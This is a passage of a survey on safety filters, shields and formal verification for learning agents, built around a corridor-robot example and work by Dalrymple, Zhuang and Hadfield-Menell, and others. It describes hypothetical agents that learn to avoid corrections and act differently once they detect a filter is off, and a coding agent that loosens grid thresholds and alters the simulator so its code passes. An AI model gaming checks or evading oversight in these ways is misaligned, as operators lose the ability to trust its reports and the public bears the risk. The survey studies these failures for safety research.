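If either condition holds, the system passes through the same states with and without the filter. If the imaginary cost is never positive, the filter never corrected anything, so removing it changes nothing. Conversely, if the system stays safe without the filter, the filter would have had nothing to correct.

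The lemma assumes that the state and action fully determine the next state, and that the simulator matches the real system. If the simulated floor is dry and the real one is slippery, a policy with no imaginary cost can still slide into the stairwell. The lemma also requires the cost to stay at or below zero at every step, but Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem guarantees this only in expectation. They leave this gap for future work. The gap matters because a single uncorrected mistake can take the unfiltered system into states the policy never encountered in training.

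S-3PO was tested without its filter on nine simulated tasks in which robots had to reach targets while avoiding hazards or pillars. Its average cost per episode was zero in four tasks and at most 0.031 in three others. With a four-legged robot, S-3PO had a cost of 0, compared with 0.383 for a policy trained behind the same filter without the imaginary cost. In a task with eight pillars, S-3PO's cost was 0.015 and the other policy's was 0.691, though S-3PO earned about a fifth less reward.

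S-3PO did worse on the other two tasks. With eight hazards, its cost was 0.171, about twice that of the policy trained without the imaginary cost. With a two-legged walking robot, its cost was 0.344, higher than the 0.240 of a policy trained with no safety measures. Costs occurred in training on this robot even with the filter on, so the filter had failed and the conditions for the lemma did not hold. All these figures are averages over only two training runs.

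Filtered training does not always leave an agent unsafe. The policy trained without the imaginary cost also had zero cost in two of the tasks, each with a single obstacle.

### Policies that cooperate with their filter

Some designers never intend the task policy to work alone. *FAITH* (2026) describes a system whose task reward contains no safety term and whose policy always runs with its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to competitive games, where an opponent can exploit a policy's weaknesses.

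They measure this weakness as exploitability. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = V^* - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi, \pi'),$$

where $J(\pi, \pi')$ is the expected payoff of $\pi$ against an opponent's policy $\pi'$, and $V^*$ is the highest payoff that any policy can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $V^*$ is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can always choose paper. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0.

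Their theorem extends the result of Oh and colleagues from one agent to two. Suppose both players have perfect filters and their task policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, meaning neither could gain by changing policy. Then their executed policies are in equilibrium in the original game if both players are restricted to safe policies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, it could propose the same actions in the filtered game. The filter would leave them unchanged, so the player would gain there too, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. A safe opponent therefore can't exploit either executed policy. The theorem doesn't cover opponents willing to take unsafe actions, and Wu and colleagues leave imperfect filters as an open problem.

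In their main experiment, two simulated four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers trained a safety filter first, then trained the task policies with the filter in place and did not penalize them when it corrected their actions. They compared the result with four other safe learning methods, each tested with and without the same filter at deployment.

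The policy trained behind the filter won 76.5% of its games, compared with 56.0% for the best of the other policies. Against its strongest opponent, it lost only 11 percentage points more games than it won, while the others lost 54 to 75 points more against theirs. A purpose-built opponent might have found weaknesses that these opponents missed. The filter was also far from perfect, since the policy violated a safety condition in 10% of its games.

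Giving the other policies the filter only at deployment made them safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, one policy's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the frequent corrections disrupted their play. A policy trained with the filter had learned tactics that worked with it. In real trials against a human, ten in each role, it completed its task seven times as attacker and seven times as defender. The next best method succeeded five times as attacker and six as defender, but the difference is too small to mean much.

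A badly timed correction from the filter can lose this game, so the ordinary reward already discourages some unsafe proposals. It does not discourage those whose corrections do no harm. The tournament's nine policies did not include the new task policy without its filter, so the results don't show how much caution that policy had learned.

### Avoiding danger or avoiding corrections

An agent that stays safe after its filter is removed has acquired a safe disposition, at least in the situations tested. The goal behind that disposition is harder to determine. Suppose the corridor robot was trained with a correction penalty, stopped proposing "left" in cell 2, and still avoids the stairwell without its filter. It may value staying out of the stairwell, it may value avoiding the penalty, or it may just have a habit of turning right. In training, the robot was corrected only when it was about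 to enter the stairwell, so all three would have led it to make the same proposals.

If the robot can't detect that the filter has been removed, removing it won't show whether the robot learned to avoid the stairwell or only the filter's corrections, because a robot that avoids penalties would behave as if the filter were still there. If the robot's observations included a signal that the filter was active, engineers could switch off both the filter and the signal and put a valuable parcel in the stairwell. A robot that went in only when the signal was off would probably have learned to avoid corrections. A robot that stayed out might still be weighing safety against reward, like the agent that accepts a violation when the reward is large enough.

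Experimenters could also have the filter block one harmless cell throughout training. If the robot still avoided that cell after the filter was removed, even with a parcel in it, this would suggest that it had learned to avoid corrections, or had formed a habit, rather than learned which cells were dangerous. A second stairwell in a new place would test whether the robot recognized stairwells at all. None of the filter-removal experiments described here included such tests.

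The imitation results show that safe behavior doesn't require a goal of safety. The policy trained only by imitation, without any rewards or penalties, had the fewest collisions in teams of 16.

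## If every constraint holds, does the agent's goal still matter?

An engineer with a sound proof that the corridor robot never enters the stairwell may not care why it stays out. The robot might value safety, dislike corrections or have a habit of turning right. If engineers could prove that a constraint held against every serious danger, perhaps they could ignore the agent's goal.

### The case for ignoring the goal

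A filter's guarantee covers every task policy, so it holds even if the agent has a proxy goal, its goal changes after deployment, or it deliberately keeps proposing harmful actions. Engineers who rely on the filter don't have to work out what the agent is pursuing, which they often can't determine from its behavior in training. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) adds that testing can't easily expose a system that behaves well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. A proof that covers all states also covers those in which such a system would behave differently.

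David Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad and was then a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, applies this reasoning directly to goal misgeneralization. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), he argues that any property can misgeneralize if people have tested it on only some of the possible states. A proof of

$$\varphi(s) \text{ for every } s \in \mathcal{C},$$

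where $\mathcal{C}$ is the certified set, leaves no untested state in $\mathcal{C}$ where $\varphi$ could fail. He therefore proposes formal proofs, with certificates that a simple program can check. Where certainty is out of reach, he would settle for a proven limit on the probability of failure.

In a later exchange about systems that shut down on a timer, Dalrymple wrote that formal verification is what "prevents inner alignment failures". An inner alignment failure occurs when a trained system pursues an objective other than the one its training rewarded, so the term includes goal misgeneralization.

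This claim is right about any failure that would violate the proven property. A proof about the stairwell doesn't rule out the corridor robot pursuing the red door, but a proof that it reaches the parcel would. So the dispute is mainly about how much people can write down and prove of what they want.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI, with three components:

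- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the corridor robot, the world model is the rule that each action moves it one cell, the specification is "never enter cell 1", and the verifier is the program that checks all 36 states. In a larger system, the guarantee might be a limit on the probability of harm, and the world model might include uncertainty about its own accuracy. The system's outputs reach the world only after the verifier approves them. The framework doesn't depend on how the system was trained, and nobody needs to understand its inner workings.

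The paper ranks safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. A hand-written rule about one limited property, such as the stairwell rule, is at level 3. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context. If designers had a level 7 specification and a verifier that could check behavior against it, a misgeneralized goal would do no harm, because any harmful behavior would fail. With a level 3 specification, the agent's goal still influences all behavior the rule doesn't cover.

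### A blocked exit

Suppose the red door in the corridor is a fire exit. When the parcel lies at cell 2, the door-seeking robot leaves it undelivered and stops people from getting out, without violating the stairwell constraint.

The intended goal can cause harm too. The designers forgot about the exit when they wrote the reward, so a robot that goes to the parcel and stops there also blocks the exit when the parcel is at cell 7. But if the parcel is equally likely to be in any of the six cells, the parcel-seeking robot blocks the exit one time in six, while the door-seeking robot blocks it every time.

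The designers could add a constraint once they notice the problem. If they forbid the robot to spend two steps in a row in cell 7, the filter sends it back to cell 6 and it returns on the next step, so the exit is blocked half the time. If they ban the robot from cell 7, the exit stays clear, but the robot can no longer reach any parcel there. A constraint strict enough to make the proxy goal harmless can also prevent the agent from doing the intended task.

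### What happens to attributes that an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that an agent can do unlimited damage if it keeps optimizing an objective that leaves out something people value. A robot that stops in front of a door, by contrast, does limited damage.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and people's utility $U(s)$ increases with each one. The robot's objective depends on only $J < L$ of these attributes and increases with each of them. Physical limits restrict the world to states with $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. Once the world reaches that limit, more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The robot changes the world gradually to make its objective as high as possible.

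Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so it would not yet have reached the best state for that objective.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Diversity would be about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being much harder. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can go below zero. Utility starts at 16.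 As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5, so an evaluation halfway through would find a clear improvement. Utility then falls to 14.1, below where it started, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero.

The loss is modest in this example because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. For any utility level $u$, however low, and any omitted attribute, optimization will eventually push utility to $u$ or below if that attribute's minimum is low enough. The theorem requires that, for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ be compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this condition,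 because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the losses elsewhere keep growing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't discuss safety constraints, but their model can represent one as a higher minimum for some attribute. If the system must keep diversity at 3 or above, the first theorem implies that it will end with diversity at exactly 3. The second theorem holds for any values of the other minimums, so protecting all but one of the omitted attributes may not be enough, because the remaining one can still fall far enough to outweigh everything else.

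The theorems concern whatever objective the robot actually maximizes, so they should apply to an acquired proxy goal as well as to a badly written reward. They also make the strong assumptions that the robot always benefits from more of what it pursues and that every attribute competes for the same resources. The door-seeking robot's goal is fully met once it reaches cell 7, so the theorems don't predict that it will go on to block other exits.

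### Why capable agents find the gaps

Suppose a specification allows a million plans, one of which is harmful. An agent that chooses at random will pick the harmful plan about once in a million tries, but an agent that compares all the plans will pick it every time if it serves the agent's goal best. The harmful plan may well serve the goal best, because a plan that ignores something people value can use more resources.

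*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A capable agent could loosen the thresholds and then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. The recorded numbers would improve while the risk of a serious blackout grew. An agent that took random actions would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

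They also estimate how much information designers would need to provide to avoid such outcomes. Let $r^*$ be the reward that expresses what the designers want and $\hat r$ the reward that the agent maximizes. If the agent knows its environment fully and its expected performance is at least a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, q\right), \qquad d_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

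The left side is the number of bits of information that $\hat r$ contains about $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}$ measures how likely a capable agent is to be able to bring about the outcome that is most attainable on average over the environments it might face. The number $q$ is close to the performance of a capable agent whose reward function was chosen without any information about what the designers want.

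With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{att}} = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million such choices, which is a lot of work but manageable for a large company. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme cases in mind, in which one outcome takes terabytes to describe and the designers must identify millions or billions of safe ones. The theorem doesn't establish that real systems are that extreme.

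It also assumes that learning how good one outcome is provides no information about any other. People's preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem allows information to carry over within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be similarly hard to bring about.

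The mathematics provides stronger support for the claim that an incomplete specification becomes more dangerous as an agent becomes more capable than for the claim that a good enough specification is impossible. The same distinction applies to proxy goals. A less capable agent with the wrong goal may never find the harmful plans that its constraints fail to exclude, but a more capable one might.

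### Specifying only catastrophes

Dalrymple accepts that people can't write down everything they value, so he would specify only the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. He wants to gain time for the harder problem of giving AI systems good values. This answers part of the objection about the blocked exit, because his plan can succeed even if some parcels go undelivered, as long as nothing terrible happens.

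A blocked fire exit can kill people, however, so the specification would have to cover many ordinary-looking situations that can lead to disaster. Dalrymple agrees that "catastrophe" is hard to specify. He says the difficulty lies in connecting human concepts to the physical processes an AI system can affect, and he hopes that roughly human-level AI systems can do much of the work of formalizing scientific models.

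Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with "harm". Designers can often find a measurable substitute that tracks harm well in normal situations, but it may stop doing so when a capable system optimizes for it. They require specifications to be fully satisfiable, so that a system that has met one has no reason to keep maximizing a safety score. But an agent that pursues a separate goal still has a reason to look for whatever the specification allows, and how hard it searches among harmful options depends on that goal.

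### Limiting the task and its duration

Dalrymple also proposes giving the system less to gain from extreme plans. Its score would have an upper limit and would depend on what it does along the way as well as the result. An agent that maximizes its probability of success can usually raise that probability a little by gaining more power, so he would cap the probability that counts toward the score at, for example, 98%. The score would also penalize changes from the course the world would have taken without powerful AI.

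Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide some support for this approach. If the robot keeps constant every attribute that its objective omits, and the objective matches people's utility for the rest, every gain in the objective is a real gain for people. But they expect this to be hard in practice, because the designers would need to limit the robot's effects on a large set of attributes they may not know about.

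They also show that regular human intervention can help. Suppose that at each check people update the objective to include the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources those attributes require. If the robot lets them make these changes, doesn't waste resources, and changes the world slowly enough between checks, people are guaranteed to benefit until several attributes matter equally. In the example of recommended content, people could change the objective before diversity had fallen too far. A robot that wastes resources can cause a net loss in any interval, however short, so in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

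Dalrymple's list includes a shutdown timer for similar reasons. A robot that switches off after ten minutes can block the exit for at most ten minutes, provided someone then moves it. If separate hardware cuts the power and the robot can't interfere with it, the robot's goal doesn't affect when it stops. But Dalrymple describes the timer as part of the score used to select the policy, and nothing that happens after the time limit counts toward that score. A policy selected this way could still have acquired a goal that extends beyond the limit, just as the corridor robot acquired the goal of reaching the door. He relies on verification to prevent this kind of inner alignment failure, so the proof would have to cover the shutdown itself.

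Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capabilities instead. They prove that even with very little information about what people want, some objective does better than an uninformed policy if optimization is limited enough. Developers already do something like this when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning, or when they stop training early. But a limited agent also does less good. Dalrymple wants to keep the underlying system powerful and restrict how people use it.

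### No proof, no deployment

Even a good specification is little use if the verifier can't check it. One commenter on Dalrymple's list doubted that model checking could ever work for a realistic model of the world, because the model would have too many states and actions. A program could examine combinations one at a time until it ran out of computing time, but it would miss some. It could instead group similar states, but its result would depend on how good the grouping was.

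Dalrymple agreed that greater precision takes more computing time, but argued that a program can still calculate a correct upper limit on the probability of failure in finite time. One method divides the states into finitely many groups and assigns each transition a range of probabilities certain to contain the true value. If the upper limit is too high to justify confidence, the policy stays contained. He called this outcome "a flop rather than a foom", using "foom" as slang for runaway growth in an AI system's power.

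A limit on risk can be correct but too loose to be useful. Suppose engineers know only that a robot's chance of losing control at each step is between 0 and 2%. Over 50 steps, they can guarantee only that the total risk is at most $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If the real chance is 0.1% per step, the total risk is only about 5%, but the engineers can't prove it, so they keep a fairly safe robot switched off.

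Refusing to deploy is a good answer to the worry that verification will fail silently. It doesn't help with harms the specification omits, because a proof can succeed even if the robot blocks the exit. It also requires every developer to wait for a proof, so Dalrymple calls for international limits on computing power. He doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and hopes AI systems will help find proofs. In another comment, he estimated that his overall plan was only about 30% likely to work in time.

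### Critics of the world model

Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, replies to several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One of them is Andrew Dickson, who argued in 2024 that proofs apply to simplified models and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had verified that its software was free of certain design errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

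Ammann answered that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A model can support a valid proof if it allows for everything the real system might do, even if it also allows for things the system would never do. Dickson also objected that advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñe replied that the framework doesn't depend on this, since a specification can allow some probability of harm.

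These replies correct the stronger version of Dickson's claim, but they don't show that anyone can build a useful model of a complicated environment. One proposed application of the framework is a system that checks whether a DNA sequence could be used to make something dangerous. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biology this would require is a thousand years beyond what scientists know. Ammann expects progress in AI to make such modeling much easier, and she argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it is sure to succeed.

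Guarantees that cover a short period are easier to obtain. Ammann describes a design much like a predictive filter, in which the verifier checks only that a cautious backup controller could still bring the system back to safety over the next few steps. This can work well for a drone, but it would be less effective against harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of content diversity, unless the specification describes what recovery from them would mean.

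### Manipulation

Some serious harms are difficult to express in a specification. A commenter on Dalrymple's list suggested that AI systems could use persuasion to make large numbers of people effectively insane. To identify a manipulative argument, a verifier might need to check whether it leads people to conclusions that are wrong by their own values, and nobody has formalized those values.

Dalrymple replied that, under his plan, a superintelligent system may communicate to people only a much smaller policy and a proof that this policy meets the specification. People would already have settled on the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than they are. The world model would also contain few assumptions about how people behave, which would make it hard for the system to design a policy that works by influencing them. He conceded that someone could deliberately build a detailed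 model of how people respond to language, but he treats that as misuse and would handle it separately. The commenter then asked how the plan could rule out propaganda while still letting a system do useful things, all of which have wide effects on the future.

A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raised a similar objection, asking how anyone could build a model that reliably covers human psychology. A model that allows any human reaction to any message would cover it, but under that model nobody could prove that even "good morning" is harmless. If the specification prohibits psychological harm, the verifier must then reject every system that talks to people. If it doesn't, a system could manipulate people without violating any constraint, and whether it did would depend on its goal and abilities.

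The same reader asked how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such systems only for tasks they could verify. Software is the most promising candidate. In another comment on Ammann's post, a reader who agreed with most of the criticism still thought that AI could help a great deal with software security. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to translate programs between programming languages. The specification would require the new program to do the same as the old one and to contain none of the listed kinds of security flaw. If a verifier proves this, the goal of the model that wrote the program hardly matters. They also suggest household robots that clean, fetch things and harm no one. Such a robot's goal still matters a great deal, because they find "harm" so hard to define.

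## Does a guarantee survive when the system leaves the certified states?

Safety proofs rest on assumptions about where a system starts, how it moves and what it can measure, and any of these assumptions can be false in deployment. Even a household robot with a perfect definition of harm would need a proof that applies to the house it works in.

### Ways to lose a guarantee

The corridor robot could lose its guarantee in at least five ways.

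| What fails | Corridor example | False assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The state is outside the certified set | The floor of cell 2 slopes toward the stairwell, and someone puts the robot down there | The system starts in a certified state |
| The dynamics exceed the assumed error | Someone polishes the floor, and a move from cell 3 carries the robot two cells | Each move covers one cell |
| A sensor misreads the state | The robot is in cell 2, but its sensor reports cell 3 | The filter knows the robot's position |
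| The model omits a variable | Cell 5 has a hatch above the stairwell, and maintenance staff sometimes leave it open | The robot's position is all that matters for safety |
| The filter finds no safe action | The filter's computer is still checking options when the robot has to act | The filter always finds a certified action in time |

In each of these cases, the proof is still valid but no longer applies, so an accident would not refute it. The robot may be safe or in danger.

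Engineers can't tell from the robot's position alone whether the guarantee applies. On the polished floor, a robot in cell 5 is in a cell the proof covers, but it moves in ways the proof doesn't account for. The failure in the last row of the table often results from another failure. When a predictive filter finds no new plan, it can normally follow the rest of its previous one. If that plan has failed too, the model or the sensors were probably already wrong.

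### How small errors add up

A slightly wrong model doesn't make a guarantee worthless. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are within $\varepsilon$ of the real ones in total variation. This means that the model and reality never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the probability that the next state lies in any given set. Then over $T$ steps,

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{violation}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{violation}) + T\varepsilon.$$

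Suppose the model and the real system run side by side, with their random events matched as closely as possible. At each step, they diverge with probability at most $\varepsilon$. After they diverge, the model gives no information about the real system, so the bound has to count every divergence as a violation.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and engineers have certified a violation probability of 0.001 over 500 steps, the bound is $0.001 + 500 \times 0.001 = 0.501$. Even with a model that is 99.9% accurate at every step, a guarantee of one violation in a thousand runs weakens to one that allows a violation in about half of them. Replacing $500 \times 0.001$ with the exact probability of at least one separation, $1 - 0.999^{500}$, lowers the bound to about 0.395.

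Better mathematics can't tighten the bound much further. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of being jolted straight into the stairwell, and the model omits this. The model's error is then 0.001 per step, and the robot falls in about 39% of 500-step runs. If the jolts instead threw it toward the red door, the model would be just as inaccurate, but the robot would never fall. The size of the model's error therefore limits the possible damage, but the actual damage also depends on where the jolts send the robot.

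Short runs are much easier to protect. Over 20 steps the simple bound is only 0.021. To keep the bound below 0.01 over 500 steps, the error per step would have to be at most 0.000018.

### A drone with a known mismatch

Engineers sometimes assume an error bound that they know is too small. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this when they moved from simulation to real quadrotors. Their predictive filter needs a bound on the mismatch, which is the distance between the model's predicted next state and the actual one. The largest mismatch was 0.0205 in their first simulator and 0.1267 for the real drone, which they modeled more simply.

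The researchers set the limit at 0.0515, the average mismatch plus three standard deviations, rather than at the largest observed mismatch, 0.1267, because the data contained many outliers. This is a sensible engineering choice, since a filter that allowed for the largest mismatch would have to keep the drone further from its limits and might often find no plan. But the proof requires the mismatch to stay within the limit at every step, and the researchers had already observed one almost two and a half times as large.

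How often the drone exceeded the limit depends on how the errors were distributed. Each flight lasted 375 control steps. If the errors had followed a bell curve, the drone would have exceeded the limit about once every two flights. For an arbitrary distribution, the average and standard deviation guarantee only that it did so on at most 10% of steps, or about 37 per flight. Exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily lead to a violation, because the filter also leaves room for errors that may not occur.

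The researchers also softened the constraints. Their filter can plan to exceed a limit on position, speed or tilt, but incurs a penalty if it does, so it can always find some action. In their first simulator, the drone violated a constraint in 0.22% of training steps with the filter on, which they attribute to the softening. They flew the real drone 25 times and report how well and how smoothly it followed its path, but not how often it violated the constraints. The policies trained with the filter flew well, scoring up to 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for a policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. These scores are evidence that the filter is practical, but the proof doesn't cover the flights.

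### Where the acquired goal comes in

While a filter's guarantee holds, the probability of a violation does not depend on the task policy's goal, but it can depend heavily on that goal once one of the guarantee's assumptions fails.

Suppose the robot slides two cells instead of one in 10% of its moves on the polished floor, but the filter still assumes it always moves one cell. The filter blocks "left" in cell 2 but allows it in cell 3. The robot starts in cell 4, and the parcel is in cell 2.

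- A robot that pursues the red door walks right and never falls.
- A robot that pursues the parcel usually passes through cell 3, where its next move left has a 10% chance of ending in the stairwell. Its total risk is 9%.
- A robot that pursues the stairwell goes to cell 2, where the filter sends it back, and then tries again from cell 3. After 20 moves left from cell 3, its risk is about 88%, and it keeps trying.

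In this example, the proxy goal happens to be the safest because it leads away from the hazard, while the intended goal carries a moderate risk. The robot that pursues the stairwell is almost certain to have an accident, even though the gap in the filter is small, because it keeps returning to the gap. A robot that didn't want an accident but valued something else near the stairwell would run the same risk each time it went back.

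The training records of the drone experiment fit this account. In the first simulator, where the filter's model was very accurate, policies trained behind the filter violated constraints in 0.22% or 0.23% of training steps, whatever the penalty for corrections. To prepare policies for the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a second simulator with noise and random changes to the dynamics. There the violation rate was 11.9% with a penalty weight of 0.1, 6.3% with a weight of 1, and 2.7% with a weight of 10. So what the policy had learned to propose seems to have mattered once the filter's model was poor. The evidence is weak, because these rates varied widely between training runs and the two simulators differed in other ways.

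The acquired goal also affects which states the system reaches, and this matters for any guarantee that rests on statistics. Let $e(s)$ be the probability that a filter makes a mistake in state $s$, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there. The filter's overall error rate is

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, e(s).$$

Suppose sunlight near the stairwell makes the filter's sensor report cell 3 in 1% of its readings at cell 2, and the sensor works perfectly elsewhere. A test with a robot that pursues the door would find no errors, because that robot never visits cell 2. On an unpolished floor, a robot that pursues the stairwell is in cell 2 at every second step, so it would get past the filter about once in 200 steps. A measured error rate is therefore valid only for policies that visit similar states. If later training or a new environment leads the robot to pursue a different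 goal, engineers have to measure the error rate again.

### Monitors that check the model

An obvious response is to keep checking whether the model still fits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines a learning agent with a computer-checked proof and a monitor that does this checking.

The method starts with a model of a car's controls and motion. The controls allow actions such as braking at any time and accelerating when it is safe. The motion follows simple equations, in which position changes with speed and speed changes with acceleration. A theorem prover (software that checks every step of a proof) establishes that no permitted sequence of actions takes the car past a stop sign. The agent then learns which permitted action to choose, and the proof holds during and after learning if the equations are accurate.

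The monitor is a formula derived from the same proof. After each step, it compares the observed change of state with the changes the model allows. If they match, the agent keeps choosing among the permitted actions. If they don't, the agent sets efficiency aside and tries to learn how to return to states where the model is accurate, which may involve actions the model would forbid. Fulton and Platzer justify this with the example of an unexpected obstacle, where an action the model labels safe leads to a crash. Following the model in such a situation may be worse than guessing.

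To guide the return, they use the monitor to measure how far the system's behavior is from the model, and use that measurement as a reward. They tested this on a simulated car following another, and compared it with a reward for simply not hitting the car in front. Their slides show lower figures for the monitor-based reward at every level of disturbance: 2 against 3 at 5%, 16 against 18 at 25%, and 24 against 41 at 50%. The slides don't label these figures, but they are probably collisions.

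The guarantee covers only the part of the state space where the model is accurate. During the return, the agent relies on what it has learned, so it could misgeneralize as in any other task. A monitor also detects a departure only after it happens. If the corridor robot first slides in cell 6, the monitor can stop it before it gets near the stairwell, but if it first slides in cell 3, the monitor detects the slide too late. The monitor would not detect the open hatch in advance, because every move would match the model until the robot fell through.

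*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the idea to several models. The agent begins with a set of candidate models and takes only actions that are safe according to all of them. It drops any model that an observation contradicts. By the paper's theorem, the system never becomes unsafe if the set contains an accurate model.

In the corridor, one candidate model might be "every move covers one cell" and another "every move covers two". At first the robot is not allowed to move left from cell 2 or cell 3. After its first one-cell move, it drops the second model and is allowed to move left from cell 3. This works if one of the two models is right. On the polished floor both are wrong, because most moves cover one cell and some cover two. The robot would probably drop the two-cell model after its first move and later slide into the stairwell from cell 3. A third model,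 "each move covers one or two cells", would prevent this. But one-cell moves could never rule it out, so even on an ordinary floor the robot would never be allowed to move left from cell 3.

### Shields with margins learned from data

Engineers can also measure the real system's probabilities and allow for the uncertainty in their measurements. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield this way:

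1. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and count what follows.
2. For each possible transition they calculate an interval that is very likely to contain its true probability.
3. They compute the lowest achievable risk from each state, assuming that an opponent always picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.
4. The shield then restricts the agent to choices that keep the worst-case risk of the whole run within a budget $p$.

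The budget for the whole run in the last step works better than a limit on each action. In the earlier example of a shortcut with a 5% risk of a crash, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 per action allowed the shortcut every time. With a budget of 0.05 for the run, the shield allows the shortcut once and then permits no further risk.

Let $\tau$ be the probability that a given interval misses its true value, and $\psi$ the number of transitions. With probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$ over the data, all the intervals are correct. In that case, every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the safety requirement in the real environment with probability at least $1 - p$ over runs.

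A short calculation shows roughly how much data this takes. Suppose the model has 1,000 transitions, the overall confidence is 95%, and an action has never led to a crash. The second column below gives the upper end of the interval for the action's crash probability. The third gives the resulting limit if the agent has to take equally risky actions for 500 steps.

| Trials without a crash | Upper limit per step | Upper limit over 500 steps |
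|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 99.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.053% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0011% | 0.5% |

No number of trials can show that a crash is impossible. The researchers therefore assume either that they know which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough trials make it very unlikely that they have missed a transition, but they could still miss one that is rarer than the assumed minimum.

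They tested the shields on two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Their shields met the required safety level in the tests, although each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Shields built from the observed frequencies without intervals often fell below that level when samples were few. With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no valid shield existed. More data let the agents earn more reward.

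Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound how much reward an agent can lose under their shield compared with the best safe policy. For discounted rewards, this bound contains the model's error multiplied by a number of steps, the same product that appears in the bound on violations above.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed set of records, for settings where nobody can run further trials. They assume knowledge of which states are unsafe and which transitions can occur. Their shield permits an action only if the worst-case probability of safely reaching a target afterward is high enough. It does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so risks can accumulate over a run, as they do with other threshold shields. Their formula is simple but produces wide intervals. With 1,000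 trials and the confidence level used in the table, it adds a margin of about 7.3 percentage points, while the first shield's method gives an upper limit of 1.1% if no crash occurred.

The approach combines the shield with a limit on how far the new policy can depart from the old one, which produced the data. When an action appears too rarely in the data, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability of choosing it. This reduces the influence of a newly acquired goal where data are scarce, but it relies on the old policy being safe there. In most tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case reward, particularly when there was little data.

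All these intervals describe the environment that produced the data. If someone polishes the floor after the trials, 95% confidence in the old probabilities does not guarantee safety on the polished floor.

### Filters that learn as they go

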